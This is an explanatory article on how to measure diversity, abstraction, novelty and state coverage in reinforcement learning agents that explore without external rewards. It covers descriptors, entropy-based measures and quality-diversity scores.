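# Measuring diversity, abstraction and open-endedness in reinforcement learning agents that explore on their own

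## What autonomous exploration is and what its measures must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and observing the results. Normally a designer decides in advance what counts as success and expresses it as a number, the reward. In autonomous exploration, the agent interacts with an environment without any outside task or reward. Many such agents set their own goals. They are appealing partly because nobody can list in advance every ability that a rich environment allows.

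The difficult part of autonomous exploration is judging the result. An agent may do a thousand different things in a day and still discover very little if they are all variations of one another.

### State, action, policy and reward

Suppose an agent acts in a simulated kitchen that holds a knife, a pot and ten vegetables. A *state* describes the kitchen at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it holds and which vegetables are still whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in one step, such as picking up the knife or slicing the carrot. The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. After each action, the kitchen enters a new state, and in the ordinary setting the agent also receives a *reward*. A designer who wants soup might set the reward to 1 when the soup is ready and 0 at every other step. The sequence of states, actions and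 rewards in one run is a *trajectory*.

Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the total as the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. Comparing two soup-making agents is then easy: run both many times and average their returns.

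Without the soup reward, the agent has only the kitchen's states, actions and rules, so it must generate its own learning signal, called an *intrinsic reward*. Murphy divides intrinsic rewards into two families. The first, knowledge-based rewards, encourages the agent to learn about its environment. The simplest is a bonus such as 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts earlier visits to state s, so the bonus is larger in rarely visited states. Another rewards surprise, measured as −log q(s′|s,a), where q(s′|s,a) is the probability the agent's learned model gave to the next state s′ after action a in state s.

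Rewarding surprise has a well-known flaw, called the noisy TV problem. A screen of random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so the agent keeps getting reward and may never leave. One remedy is to reward information gain instead, which is the amount by which a new observation changes the agent's model of the world. The flaw also affects evaluation, because an agent that stayed in front of the static would show a high and steady intrinsic reward while discovering nothing.

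### Agents that set their own goals

In the second family, competence-based rewards, the agent receives a reward for reaching goals it has set itself. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved the goal. For "slice the carrot", the code might be a list of numbers that stands for the sentence, and the function might return 1 when the carrot is in slices. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a|s,g), takes the goal g as an extra input, so one network can act differently in the same kitchen depending on the goal. A *skill* is a goal together with the policy for reaching it. An agent that generates its own goals and learns to reach them is *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

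Such an agent runs in a loop. It observes the starting state, picks a goal, acts, and stores the trajectory. It then relabels the trajectory with the goals it achieved, whatever the original goal was. If the agent fails at a goal involving the carrot but ends with an onion in the pot, the trajectory becomes a successful example of "put the onion in the pot". The agent uses these examples to compute its own rewards and update its policy. More advanced versions also update how they represent and choose goals.

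Whether an agent counts as "autotelic" depends partly on where one draws its boundary. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a game-playing system that selects, at the start of each episode, how much weight to put on intrinsic versus external reward. Its designers did not speak of goals, but the system qualifies if one treats the weighting as a goal and the selector as part of the agent.

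Newer agents use language models for some or all of this. In LMA3, for example, a language model proposes goals in a text-based kitchen. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts older curiosity methods, which attach internal rewards to single actions, with agents that write out whole goals in ordinary language. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) may have given agents the most freedom so far. In *Is this machine playing?*, they left thirteen copies of a coding assistant alone for thirty hours each on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored, but did not name any activity. This is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the agents carried their experience forward in text files and nobody trained a policy on it, but evaluating them poses the same problem.

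### Why a task score is not enough

One of the thirteen agents never went onto any of the island's raised platforms. It spent most of its thirty hours laying out figures on the ground, including a compass, a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat. Eight of the others climbed to the island's highest point. A score for height reached would rank the agent that drew figures last and leave out its drawings, while a score for drawings might reverse the order. There is no special reason to prefer either score, since nobody asked the agents to climb or draw.

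The agent's success rate on its own goals is no better as a measure, because an agent that picks only easy goals will reach nearly all of them and score higher than one that keeps attempting harder goals.

Colas and colleagues argue that these agents are hard to evaluate because the space of possible behaviours can quickly grow beyond what an experimenter can survey. Ideally, they say, people would interact with a trained agent to probe the breadth and depth of its abilities. They accept that science also needs more objective measures, and list several proxies: how much of the environment the agent visited, whether it can reach goals held back from training, how well it learns a later task, and how well it copes with distractions. Each proxy still depends in some way on the experimenter's judgement; testing on held-back goals, for instance, favours whatever the experimenter thought relevant.

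Performance on later tasks can show that agents learned something useful while exploring. Cloos and colleagues set their agents four measurable goals after the thirty hours of free exploration, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and the experienced agents generally beat inexperienced ones. This doesn't show that the agents had found many kinds of behaviour, because one good technique for stacking or jumping could produce the same advantage.

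### Variants and kinds

From its fifteenth hour to its thirtieth, another island agent laid a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial, a star, an octagon and, later, Orion and the Southern Cross. It used the same twelve cubes, one rock and one ring each time. These patterns could be counted as many discoveries or as many examples of a single discovery.

Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in computer simulations, have met this problem for decades. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, make novelty relative to a description. An observer has a *model* of the system, which says what types of thing it contains and how they relate. Behind the model is a *meta-model*, the stock of concepts from which one can write such models, much as the key to a map fixes what the map can show. They then sort changes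 by how much of the description has to give way:

- *Variation* fits inside the existing model. A finch's beak gets larger, or a price changes.
- *Innovation* forces a change in the model, though the old concepts still suffice. A new species enters an ecosystem.
- *Emergence* needs a concept that the meta-model lacks. Single cells come together as a many-celled organism.

Taylor (2018) uses the same three levels in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* and calls them *exploratory*, *expansive* and *transformational* novelty. The examples come from simulated creatures that evolve bodies and movements. A limb of a new length is exploratory. Walking on legs is expansive if earlier creatures only slithered, because "moving forward over land" was already a concept. Flight is transformational if everything had stayed on the ground before.

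Suppose the kitchen agent has sliced nine vegetables, then slices the tenth and later combines several ingredients into a meal for the first time. Slicing the tenth vegetable is variation, or exploratory novelty, under any sensible description. Which class of novelty the meal belongs to depends on what the evaluator wrote down at the start.

| The evaluator's starting description | Tenth vegetable sliced | First meal |
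|---|---|---|
| Actions on one object at a time, with no concept of joining objects | variation / exploratory | emergence / transformational |
| The same actions, plus a general concept of joining objects that no listed action yet uses | variation / exploratory | innovation / expansive |
| A full list of recipes, including this one | variation / exploratory | variation / exploratory |

A behaviour's kind therefore depends on the description the evaluator uses. A *kind* is a class of behaviours that the evaluator treats as alike in what matters, and a *variant* is another member of a class the agent has already found. The evaluator should fix the description before seeing the results and publish it, so that others can check the claims based on it.

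The two classifications compare events with different descriptions, which affects the count. Banzhaf and colleagues use the current description, which grows with each discovery. Once the first meal has added the concept of joining objects, a second and different meal is at most an innovation. Taylor compares everything with the initial description, so later novelties of the same sort keep the original label, because each can open up further possibilities, as the first one did. Anyone who plots discoveries over time has to say which rule they used. If the description grows, the curve for the highest class can flatten simply because the description already includes the earlier discoveries.

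The other disagreement is over whether endless variation counts as open-endedness, the continued production of things an observer finds new. Banzhaf and colleagues say it does not. A running car, for example, goes through events all day without any change in the number or kind of its parts. Taylor does count endless variation if the novelties are adaptive, because a fixed space of possibilities may be too large for any process to exhaust in the lifetime of the universe. That is a fair point about evolution, but Banzhaf and colleagues' stricter rule seems more useful for judging an exploring agent, because an evaluator wants to detect when an agent is only slicing vegetables in new orders. "Adaptive" also has no obvious meaning for an agent without a task.

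Measures of complexity and divergence can rise even when no new kind of action appears. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) examines a simulation by Arend Hintze in which agents walk over a grid by following a string of three symbols (left, right and forward). Agents score more for squares that few others have crossed. Over the generations, the strings became exponentially more complex, as measured by how far a standard program could compress them, and separate runs became increasingly different from one another. Hintze nevertheless found the evolved behaviour underwhelming. Taylor argues that all the novelty was exploratory, because the symbols had fixed meanings and agents could only turn and step.

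### Entropy, effective number and mutual information

Once an evaluator has settled on categories, three quantities recur. Let pᵢ be the share of the agent's behaviour that falls into category i. The *entropy* of the shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when everything falls into one category. For n categories, it reaches its maximum, log n, when all the shares are equal. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

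Entropy is awkward to read as an amount of diversity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical study of the measures that ecologists use, gives the example of a plague that wipes out nine in ten of a million equally common species. Entropy falls by only about 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one, entropy falls by 21%, so the smaller loss looks like the larger. The remedy is to take the exponential:

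D = exp(H), or 2 to the power H when H is in bits.

This is the *effective number*. Four equally common kinds have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the effective number is about 3.36. If there is only one kind, the effective number is 1. In the plague example it drops by 90%, as it should. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number as the number of types a perfectly balanced collection would need to be equally diverse. The paper also places it in a wider family of measures, the Hill numbers, which have a parameter that sets how much weight rare types receive.

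However, the effective number takes the categories as given and ignores how similar they are. A forest of ten equally common species scores 10 whether the species are all larches or very different trees. In the kitchen, slicing ten vegetables scores 10 if the evaluator lists each vegetable separately and 1 if "slicing" is a single category. *Entropy and Diversity* gives an example with two equally common genera, one with 45 equally common species and the other with 5. The effective number of species is 2 × √45 × √5 = 30, while the effective number of genera is 2. If genera stand for kinds and species for variants, the same agent scores 30 when the evaluator counts variants and 2 when the evaluator counts kinds.

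The number also depends only on each kind's share, so an agent that found four kinds in its first hour and then repeated them evenly for a year scores 4 both after that hour and at the end of the year.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(G;S) = H(S) − H(S|G).

Here G could be the goal the agent was given and S the state it ended in. H(S|G) is the uncertainty about the end state that remains once the goal is known. Suppose there are four equally frequent goals and four equally frequent end states. If every goal reliably leads to its own end state, H(S) is 2 bits, H(S|G) is 0, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the end state is random whatever the goal, H(S|G) is also 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. The effective number of end states is 4 in both cases, but only the first agent has any control over which one occurs.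 Murphy gives this formula for *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's influence over what happens next, which some agents maximise as their intrinsic reward. This measure also ignores whether the end states differ in kind, so an agent that reliably reaches four goals, each to slice a different vegetable, still scores the full 2 bits.

### What an evaluator has to find out

The effective number can measure how many kinds of behaviour the agent has found, once the categories have been defined on a description fixed in advance. Most of the effort goes into justifying the categories.

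Measures must show how abstract an agent's goals are, because two agents with equal goal counts can differ widely in abstraction. A goal that names one position for one block applies to a single arrangement of the world, while "Grow any blue object", one of the language goals that Colas and colleagues cite, covers many objects and many ways of growing them.

A measure of exploration must show whether the agent can repeat what it did, because an agent can build a tower once by luck. Cloos and colleagues questioned whether their own agents had learned techniques or only written that they had. When they deleted the notes on a technique from an agent's memory, performance dropped on the task that needed it, which is good evidence that the notes held a usable skill.

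Measures must also show whether an agent keeps producing new kinds of things. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) makes this the core of open-endedness, which it defines as a process that from time to time, and without end, produces something an observer considers novel. No finite run can show that novelty continues without end, but a thirty-hour run can show whether the last new kind appeared in the third hour or the twenty-ninth.

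## Choosing what counts as a behaviour

An evaluator has to decide which features of a behaviour to record before they can say when the last new kind of behaviour appeared. In *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) recorded 18 measurements of a simulated six-legged robot's joints and body ten times a second, so even a three-second walk produced 540 numbers. Two walks would almost never match on all 540, so an evaluator who required an exact match would count nearly every walk as a new behaviour.

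A *descriptor* reduces this record to the features the evaluator wants to compare. It is a function φ that turns a trajectory τ into a short list of numbers or labels, b = φ(τ), such as the robot's final position. It also needs a tolerance, because two final positions a millimetre apart should probably count as one behaviour. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes the tolerance as a sort of resolution, with behaviours that land in the same small region of descriptor space counting as one type.

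Much of the evidence about descriptors comes from quality-diversity algorithms, which search for many good solutions that differ from one another. A typical one divides descriptor space into cells and keeps the best solution for each cell. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods for learning skills and pointed out that almost all diversity metrics in this field depend crucially on the descriptor.

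The tolerance alone can change a result. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) counts how many cells several search algorithms filled, using coarser and finer cells. The ranking of the algorithms was mostly stable, but it sometimes changed when each dimension had more than ten divisions. With cells that small, each pattern fell into its own cell, so the measure no longer distinguished varied patterns from near-copies. The researchers chose seven divisions.

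### Two robots and two rankings

Suppose robot A walks to six places, always with the same gait, and robot B walks to only two places but has three gaits. Each robot visits its places equally often, and B uses each gait equally often on the way to each place. The effective number of behaviours then depends on the descriptor:

| Descriptor | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Final place | 6 | 2 |
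| Gait | 1 | 3 |
| Place and gait together | 6 | 6 |

Robot A has more behaviours if we count final places, and robot B has more if we count gaits. If we count combinations of the two, they tie, although the robots have little in common. The tie depends on B using all three of its gaits for both places. If B used two gaits only for one place and the third only for the other, it would have just three combinations, fewer than A.

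Entropy shows how much each descriptor discards. Because the descriptor is a function of the trajectory,

H(τ) = H(b) + H(τ|b),

where H(b) is the diversity the descriptor records and H(τ|b) is the diversity that remains among behaviours with the same record. If place and gait are all that matters, each robot has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits in total. Final place records all 2.58 bits for A, but only 1 bit for B, and the missing 1.58 bits are B's three gaits. Grillotti and Cully use the same identity to argue that a good descriptor should lose as little of the trajectory as possible.

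They also ran something close to this example on a real search problem. One search collected policies that took the six-legged robot to different final positions, and another collected policies that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. A third search, using an algorithm called AURORA, learned its own descriptor from the full trajectories. They then scored every collection under each hand-written descriptor. The search that had used a given descriptor always filled the most cells under it. Under descriptors they had not used, the searches with hand-written descriptors did no better than AURORA and sometimes did worse. AURORA also found several ways to roll the robot onto its back, while the position and foot-contact searches found none, a difference that comparing final positions alone would not have revealed.

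### What each descriptor leaves out

Six types of descriptor are in common use or easy to apply to an exploring agent.

| Descriptor | What it leaves out | What it costs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | The route and the way of moving | Two or three numbers per run | The experimenter |
| Hand-picked features, such as foot contact | Anything the expert did not pick | Knowledge of the task, often trial and error | The expert |
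| Discretised images | Fine detail and anything out of view | Little computing, but many meaningless differences | Whoever sets the camera and the resolution |
| Achievement lists | Anything off the list, and how the agent did it | Writing a test for every item | The author of the list |
| Language descriptions | Whatever the describer does not mention | A description of every trajectory, and checks that it is true | The describer, and whoever instructs it |
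| Learned embeddings | Whatever the network can drop at little loss | Training, and numbers that are hard to interpret | Whoever picks the training data and objective |

Final position can be a good descriptor when places are hard to reach. In two of Chalumeau and colleagues' tasks, a legged robot starts in a maze or in front of a trap, and a robot that ends up in many different places must have found its way around the walls. On open ground, the same variety of final positions shows only that the robot can walk in many directions. Final position also fails to distinguish different routes to the same place. Grillotti and Cully's earlier *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) shows this with a robot that plays air hockey, where many differently shaped puck paths end in the same part of the table and so have similar final-position descriptors.

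Hand-picked features can record how an agent moves, but they reflect what somebody thought relevant. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) lists descriptors from earlier robot studies and finds that many use only a few traits, and many record only the final state or an average over the whole trial. Averages lose the order of events. For example, the usual foot-contact descriptor gives the share of time each foot spends on the ground, so a robot that lifts its feet in turn can get the same record as one that hops on all of them at once. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) uses average joint angles instead, and reports that its robot covered four times as much of the space of possible averages as the robots it was compared with. Part of the difference comes from what the other methods were built to do, since one had converged on the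 single gait with the highest reward and another had learned only eight behaviours.

A discretised image is a screenshot shrunk to a coarse grid with a few shades of grey. It needs no knowledge of the task, which makes it attractive for video games. But a grid of 8 by 8 squares with 8 shades allows about 6 × 10⁵⁷ pictures, and passing clouds or random static would keep producing new ones. An object in the agent's bag, however, may not show up at all. Images are also not entirely neutral. Grillotti and Cully say of their own earlier work that a picture taken at the end of a run, from a suitable angle, already contains a good deal of prior knowledge, because somebody decided that the end of the run and that angle mattered.

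Items on an achievement list, such as "boiled water" or "served a meal", are easy to understand and to compare across agents, and a careful designer can make each one a separate kind of behaviour. But the list is finite, so an agent that completes it can't score any higher, whatever it does next.

Language descriptions can cover behaviour that nobody expected, at the level of generality people ordinarily use. But one trajectory has many true descriptions. If an agent slices a carrot, both "sliced the carrot" and "prepared a vegetable" are accurate, but slicing a potato next would count as a new behaviour only under the first description. The measure therefore depends on the describer's habits and, if the describer is a language model, on its mistakes too.

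Learned embeddings usually come from an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor. They capture whatever helps rebuild the input, which may not be what an observer cares about. AURORA also retrains its autoencoder as new behaviours come in, so a count from the third hour can't be compared with one from the twenty-ninth unless the evaluator rescores both with the final network. Another option is to train the descriptor on people's judgements, so that those people decide what counts as a behaviour. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) does this, but its learned descriptors produced much less coverage than the reference descriptor that stood for what people wanted.

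Recording every feature doesn't remove the need to choose among them. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues calculate that dividing each of 50 features into only two parts would produce about 10¹⁵ cells. Other ways of dividing the space keep the number of cells manageable, but they don't determine which of the 50 features matter.

### The meta-diversity argument

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) make the most direct argument against relying on a single descriptor. They hold that there is no one true measure of interesting diversity, because what is interesting depends on the observer and their purposes. An agent can therefore be very diverse in one descriptor space and hardly diverse at all in another.

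They tested this on Lenia, a simulation in which patterns grow on a grid according to simple local rules, somewhat like a smooth version of Conway's Game of Life. Their explorer chose the starting pattern and the settings of the rules. In each round it picked a target in its descriptor space, took the settings that had come closest to the target so far, changed them slightly and ran the simulation again. They built five descriptors. Three used standard statistics of texture, outline and activity, and two came from neural networks. They ran the explorer with each descriptor for 5,000 experiments and repeated this ten times.

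Every version reached high diversity under its own descriptor and did poorly under the other four. The clearest case is the texture descriptor, which the researchers had designed to capture textures in general. Its explorer filled the space with vertical stripes of different widths, which scored very well under that descriptor, but most people would have seen one kind of pattern.

Their remedy is to search for what they call *meta-diversity*, which means learning several different descriptors and looking for diverse patterns under each. Their implementation, HOLMES, starts with one autoencoder. When the autoencoder stops improving, HOLMES freezes it, sorts the patterns into two groups and trains a new network on each group. After eleven such splits there are 23 networks, and the explorer chooses among the most specialised ones when it sets a target. An explorer with a single autoencoder found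 diverse compact shapes but little diversity among spreading stripes and spirals. HOLMES found more diversity than random search in both categories. When a simulated user steered the search by giving about six scores after each split to show which groups it preferred, diversity in the preferred category rose further.

Lenia has no agent that acts and learns a policy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But Grillotti and Cully's robot searches show the same pattern, and the argument doesn't depend on the type of system. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares a descriptor to an ordinary objective because both limit which possibilities a search will reach. Researchers who remove the reward to keep their preferences from guiding an agent can reintroduce those preferences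 through their choice of descriptor.

A more recent robotics experiment suggests that searching with several descriptors can help even when the results are judged by only one. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) asked a language model to propose four moments in a robot arm's movement and four quantities to measure. Pairing each moment with each quantity gave 16 descriptors, such as the gripper's position at first contact with a mug, and one algorithm searched under all 16 at once. The researchers then scored the results under an expert's descriptor that the language model had not seen. For grasping a mug, the combined search filled about 376 cells of the expert's space, while a search that used the expert's descriptor from the start filled about 6.

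The researchers think this happens because the expert's descriptor separates meaningful differences but gives a search few intermediate steps to build on, while the cruder descriptors quickly supply many successful movements. They expect the expert's descriptor to perform best in longer runs. Even so, a descriptor that guides a search well may be poor for judging the result, and vice versa.

### The case for a fixed descriptor

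If each agent is scored with its own descriptor, every agent can rank first. A fixed descriptor at least allows agents to be compared. *QED* (2020), a study of robot swarms, could compare four searches that had each used a different descriptor only because the researchers projected all the results into one common space. Etcheverry and colleagues also needed fixed descriptors to show that the single-descriptor explorers were lopsided and that HOLMES was less so.

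Scoring every method in the same fixed space can also expose inflated counts. When Garrabé and colleagues had the arm push a mug across a table, their method found 85,518 successful movements, but these filled only about 141 cells of the expert's space, or roughly 600 movements per cell. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which isn't designed to produce diverse movements, found 455 movements but filled only about 9 cells, while the search with the expert's descriptor found 110 movements and filled 110 cells. Comparing raw counts was unfair to the expert-descriptor search because it stored only one movement per cell, and counting cells in the common space corrects for that.

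A comparison can be consistent and still favour some methods. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that two of their eight methods searched with the same descriptors that were later used to score them. The rankings also changed between tasks. AURORA came first of the eight when a four-legged robot could walk in any direction and the score used its final position, but fourth when the robot had to run forward and the score used foot contact. The method that came first on the running task had come fifth on the other. The two tasks had different rewards, and the score counted performance as well as diversity, so the change can't be attributed to the descriptor alone.

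Some methods avoid using a hand-written descriptor. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) divides policies into groups and rewards each group for visiting states from which a trained classifier can identify the group. The search no longer needs a hand-written descriptor, but the classifier still takes a particular set of state variables as input, and comparing the results with another algorithm's still requires a common measure.

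The objection to single descriptors is compatible with the case for fixed ones, because an agent can search under many changing descriptors while the evaluator scores it under a few fixed ones. But an evaluator can't justify fixing one descriptor and calling the result "diversity" without saying of what. One way to defend the choice of descriptors is to compare them with human judgement. Etcheverry and colleagues asked a human evaluator which patterns looked diverse, then picked the descriptors, out of five, that agreed best with the answers. Agreement was 98% for the outline descriptor on compact shapes and 92% for the activity descriptor on spreading patterns.

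### Leaving out irrelevant variation

A descriptor can also record too much. In *VANDERER*, Devarakonda, Goswami and colleagues (2026) built a system that explores unfamiliar towns in a driving simulator using images from one camera. Researchers usually judge indoor exploration by the area a robot has covered, but that measure would credit a car for illegally leaving the road. Devarakonda and colleagues instead measured the share of the town's road network that the car visited, and added a second measure that penalises driving over the same stretch again.

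They base this exclusion on what the score should mean, and did not test how much difference it makes. Their system covered 61% of the roads on average, against 28% for an older method that heads for the edges of the mapped area. They do not report the area each one covered, so it is unclear whether scoring by area would have changed the order. It might have, because the older method often aimed for gaps outside the legal road. Whether the exclusion is appropriate also depends on the vehicle's purpose, since a search-and-rescue vehicle could need to explore the ground beside the road.

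*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) uses expert demonstrations to exclude irrelevant variation. In the paper's example, a robot asked for a cup should try different cups, not wave its arm about or pick up a plate. The coverage measure therefore counts only directions in feature space along which expert demonstrations vary noticeably. This works well if the experts have shown every kind of behaviour worth having, but it is risky for an agent meant to discover new kinds, because a behaviour no expert demonstrated may score zero.

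### A procedure for evaluators

Fixing a descriptor before the run means writing down which quantities it uses, when it measures them, and how close two records must be to count as the same. The timing is easy to forget, but the gripper's position at first contact and its position at the end describe different things. Writing this down first prevents an evaluator from choosing the descriptor that makes a favoured agent look best when several are reasonable.

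Next, the evaluator should list differences that should not count, such as off-road driving or the time on a clock in the corner of the screen, and remove them from the descriptor. A simple check is to run one unchanged policy many times. If that policy fills several cells, the descriptor is picking up chance variation, or the tolerance is too fine. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that noise can put a solution in the wrong cell, and that taking the median of repeated evaluations, perhaps a hundred for each solution, is a simple fix but takes a lot of computation.

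Finally, the evaluator should rank the agents again under a second descriptor, chosen to record what the main one discards. Pairing final position with foot contact makes a much harder test than pairing it with distance from the start, which would nearly always give the same ranking. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly uses some measures that compare the sequences of actions a testing program chose and another that compares the resulting positions and speeds of the vehicles. The evaluator should also say whether any agent trained on either descriptor.

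If the ranking is the same under both descriptors, the claim that one agent is more diverse has some support beyond a single choice of features. When the ranking reverses, as it does for the two walking robots, the evaluator should report that robot A reaches more places and robot B has more gaits, because averaging the scores would hide this difference.

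## Measuring coverage of states and checkpoints

Once an evaluator has fixed a descriptor and a tolerance, the simplest thing to measure is how much of the resulting space the agent reached. *Coverage* is the share of a fixed list that the agent reached at least once:

coverage = (listed cells reached) / (all cells on the list).

The list used to measure coverage can contain the equal cells of a grid laid over a robot's possible positions, or checkpoints such as "opened the fridge". Ten thousand visits to a cell count the same as one. The formula is simple, but the result depends heavily on where the grid ends, how long the agent runs, and which visits the evaluator counts.

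### Computing grid coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) measure coverage in a typical way in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to perform many skills, with a code telling the policy which skill to carry out. They then drew 48 codes at random, ran each skill once for a fixed number of steps, and pooled the trajectories. From these they computed the share of grid cells the robot had entered inside a square from −30 to 30 on each axis.

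They chose those bounds because the robot could not get any further in the goal-reaching tasks they planned for later. This keeps irrelevant areas out of the score, but it also makes a measure of task-free exploration depend on a task. A robot that walked out to 40 would get no credit for the distance it covered beyond the bounds.

Bounds that are too wide lower every coverage score. CartPole is a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, point out that its documentation gives cart positions up to 4.8 and pole angles up to 24° on either side, but an episode ends once the cart passes 2.4 or the pole passes 12°. On a grid drawn from the documented bounds, an agent that reached every possible state would fill only a quarter of the cells. Some state spaces are unbounded. The spacecraft in LunarLander, another standard exercise, can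 fly arbitrarily high, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a maximum height.

Even sensible bounds can enclose cells that no agent could reach. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, give the example of the Ant robot walking among solid blocks, where the grid includes the ground under the blocks. If the robot covers 60% of that grid, it could have missed many reachable cells or none. In a small gridworld, the evaluator can count the reachable cells and report the fraction visited. In most other environments, coverage is mainly useful for comparisons on the same grid.

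The number of rollouts, or separate runs of the policy, also limits the score. Suppose Chang and colleagues' square were divided into 3,600 cells, each one unit wide, and each rollout lasted 200 steps. Five rollouts could then enter at most about 1,000 cells, or 28%, however varied the skills were. With 48 rollouts, this limit disappears. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if the agents had the same number of rollouts of the same length.

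The budget can also be the number of skills run in sequence. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, run every possible chain of skills of a given length and measure the share of distinct final states these chains reach. They repeat this for different chain lengths and take the area under the curve. Five skills, for example, give 125 chains of length three. This measure favours skills that combine well. If one skill picks up a wrench and another picks up a hammer, running both leaves the agent with both tools, whereas two skills that each disturb everything may undo each other's work. On this measure, skills trained to change one variable at a time covered about three times as much as ordinary ones. Counting the cells that single skills pass through could have failed to show this difference.

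### All of training or the final policy

An evaluator can count every cell the agent entered during training, or only the cells the current policy enters in fresh rollouts. The first count never falls, while the second drops if the agent forgets how to reach some of those cells.

*METRA* (2023), which introduced a method for learning skills that lead to states far apart, uses both measures. It reports the current policy's coverage when comparing its method with other skill-learning methods. For comparisons with pure exploration methods, which try to visit every state rather than learn repeatable skills, it reports the total coverage over all training trajectories. This is fairer because an exploring agent may visit different regions at different points in training, so no single snapshot of its policy would show its full range. METRA's method still had higher coverage in most environments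 under this more generous count.

The generous count failed in a simulated kitchen with six predefined tasks, such as opening a cabinet. Most methods completed all six by accident at some point in training and so got the top score, which meant the researchers had to use other measures there. They also compared agents by hours of computing time rather than environment steps, because the underlying learning programs differed so much. A ranking by steps could have come out differently.

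Suppose an agent spends a hundred steps in each of ten rooms in turn. Its training record covers all ten rooms, but its final policy covers only one. Coverage over training measures what the agent has encountered, while coverage by the final policy indicates what it can do now, although the policy may have reached a room by luck.

### Quality-diversity score

The *quality-diversity score* adds up how well the agent performs in each cell it has filled:

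QD = Σ fᵢ, summed over the filled cells,

where fᵢ is the fitness, or performance, of the best solution in cell i. If one robot has ten gaits with a fitness of 0.3 each, it scores 3. Another with four gaits at 0.9 scores 3.6 and ranks higher, despite filling fewer cells. For this reason researchers usually report coverage alongside the score, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do.

The sum makes sense only if each cell counts once. Otherwise, a hundred near-copies of a good walker, each with a fitness of 0.9, would score 90. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared search methods that organise their solutions on a grid with methods that don't, so they projected every collection onto a common grid before scoring it. They placed its cells at random so that it wouldn't match the grid any method had searched with. They also ran a version of one method that used the same grid for searching and scoring,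 and treated its result as an upper bound for grid-based searches.

The grid started empty at each measurement. The alternative, a "passive archive", keeps every solution found since the beginning of the run. As with coverage, this counts solutions that the search has since lost.

For an agent without a task, it isn't obvious what f should be. Some qualities apply to almost any behaviour, such as low energy use, which was the fitness in the plain Ant task. But penalties like this are usually negative numbers, so adding a new cell would reduce the total unless the evaluator adds a constant to every score. The size of that constant affects how much a new cell counts compared with an improvement in an old one. Where no natural quality exists, coverage alone is less misleading.

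### Visitation entropy

Coverage doesn't measure how an agent divides its time. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 visits to a grid of ten cells. If one visits every cell 100 times and the other visits one cell 991 times and each of the remaining nine once, they have the same coverage.

| | Even visits | Concentrated visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per cell | 100 in each | 991 in one, 1 in each of nine |
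| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 1 | 0.03 |
| Effective number of cells | 10 | 1.07 |

*Visitation entropy* is the entropy of the visit shares, where each cell's share is its number of visits divided by the total across all cells. For the second agent, using natural logarithms, the crowded cell contributes 0.009 and the other nine together contribute 0.062. The sum is 0.071, and exp(0.071) is about 1.07. An agent that never left the first cell would get exactly 1, so the two barely differ in where they spent their time.

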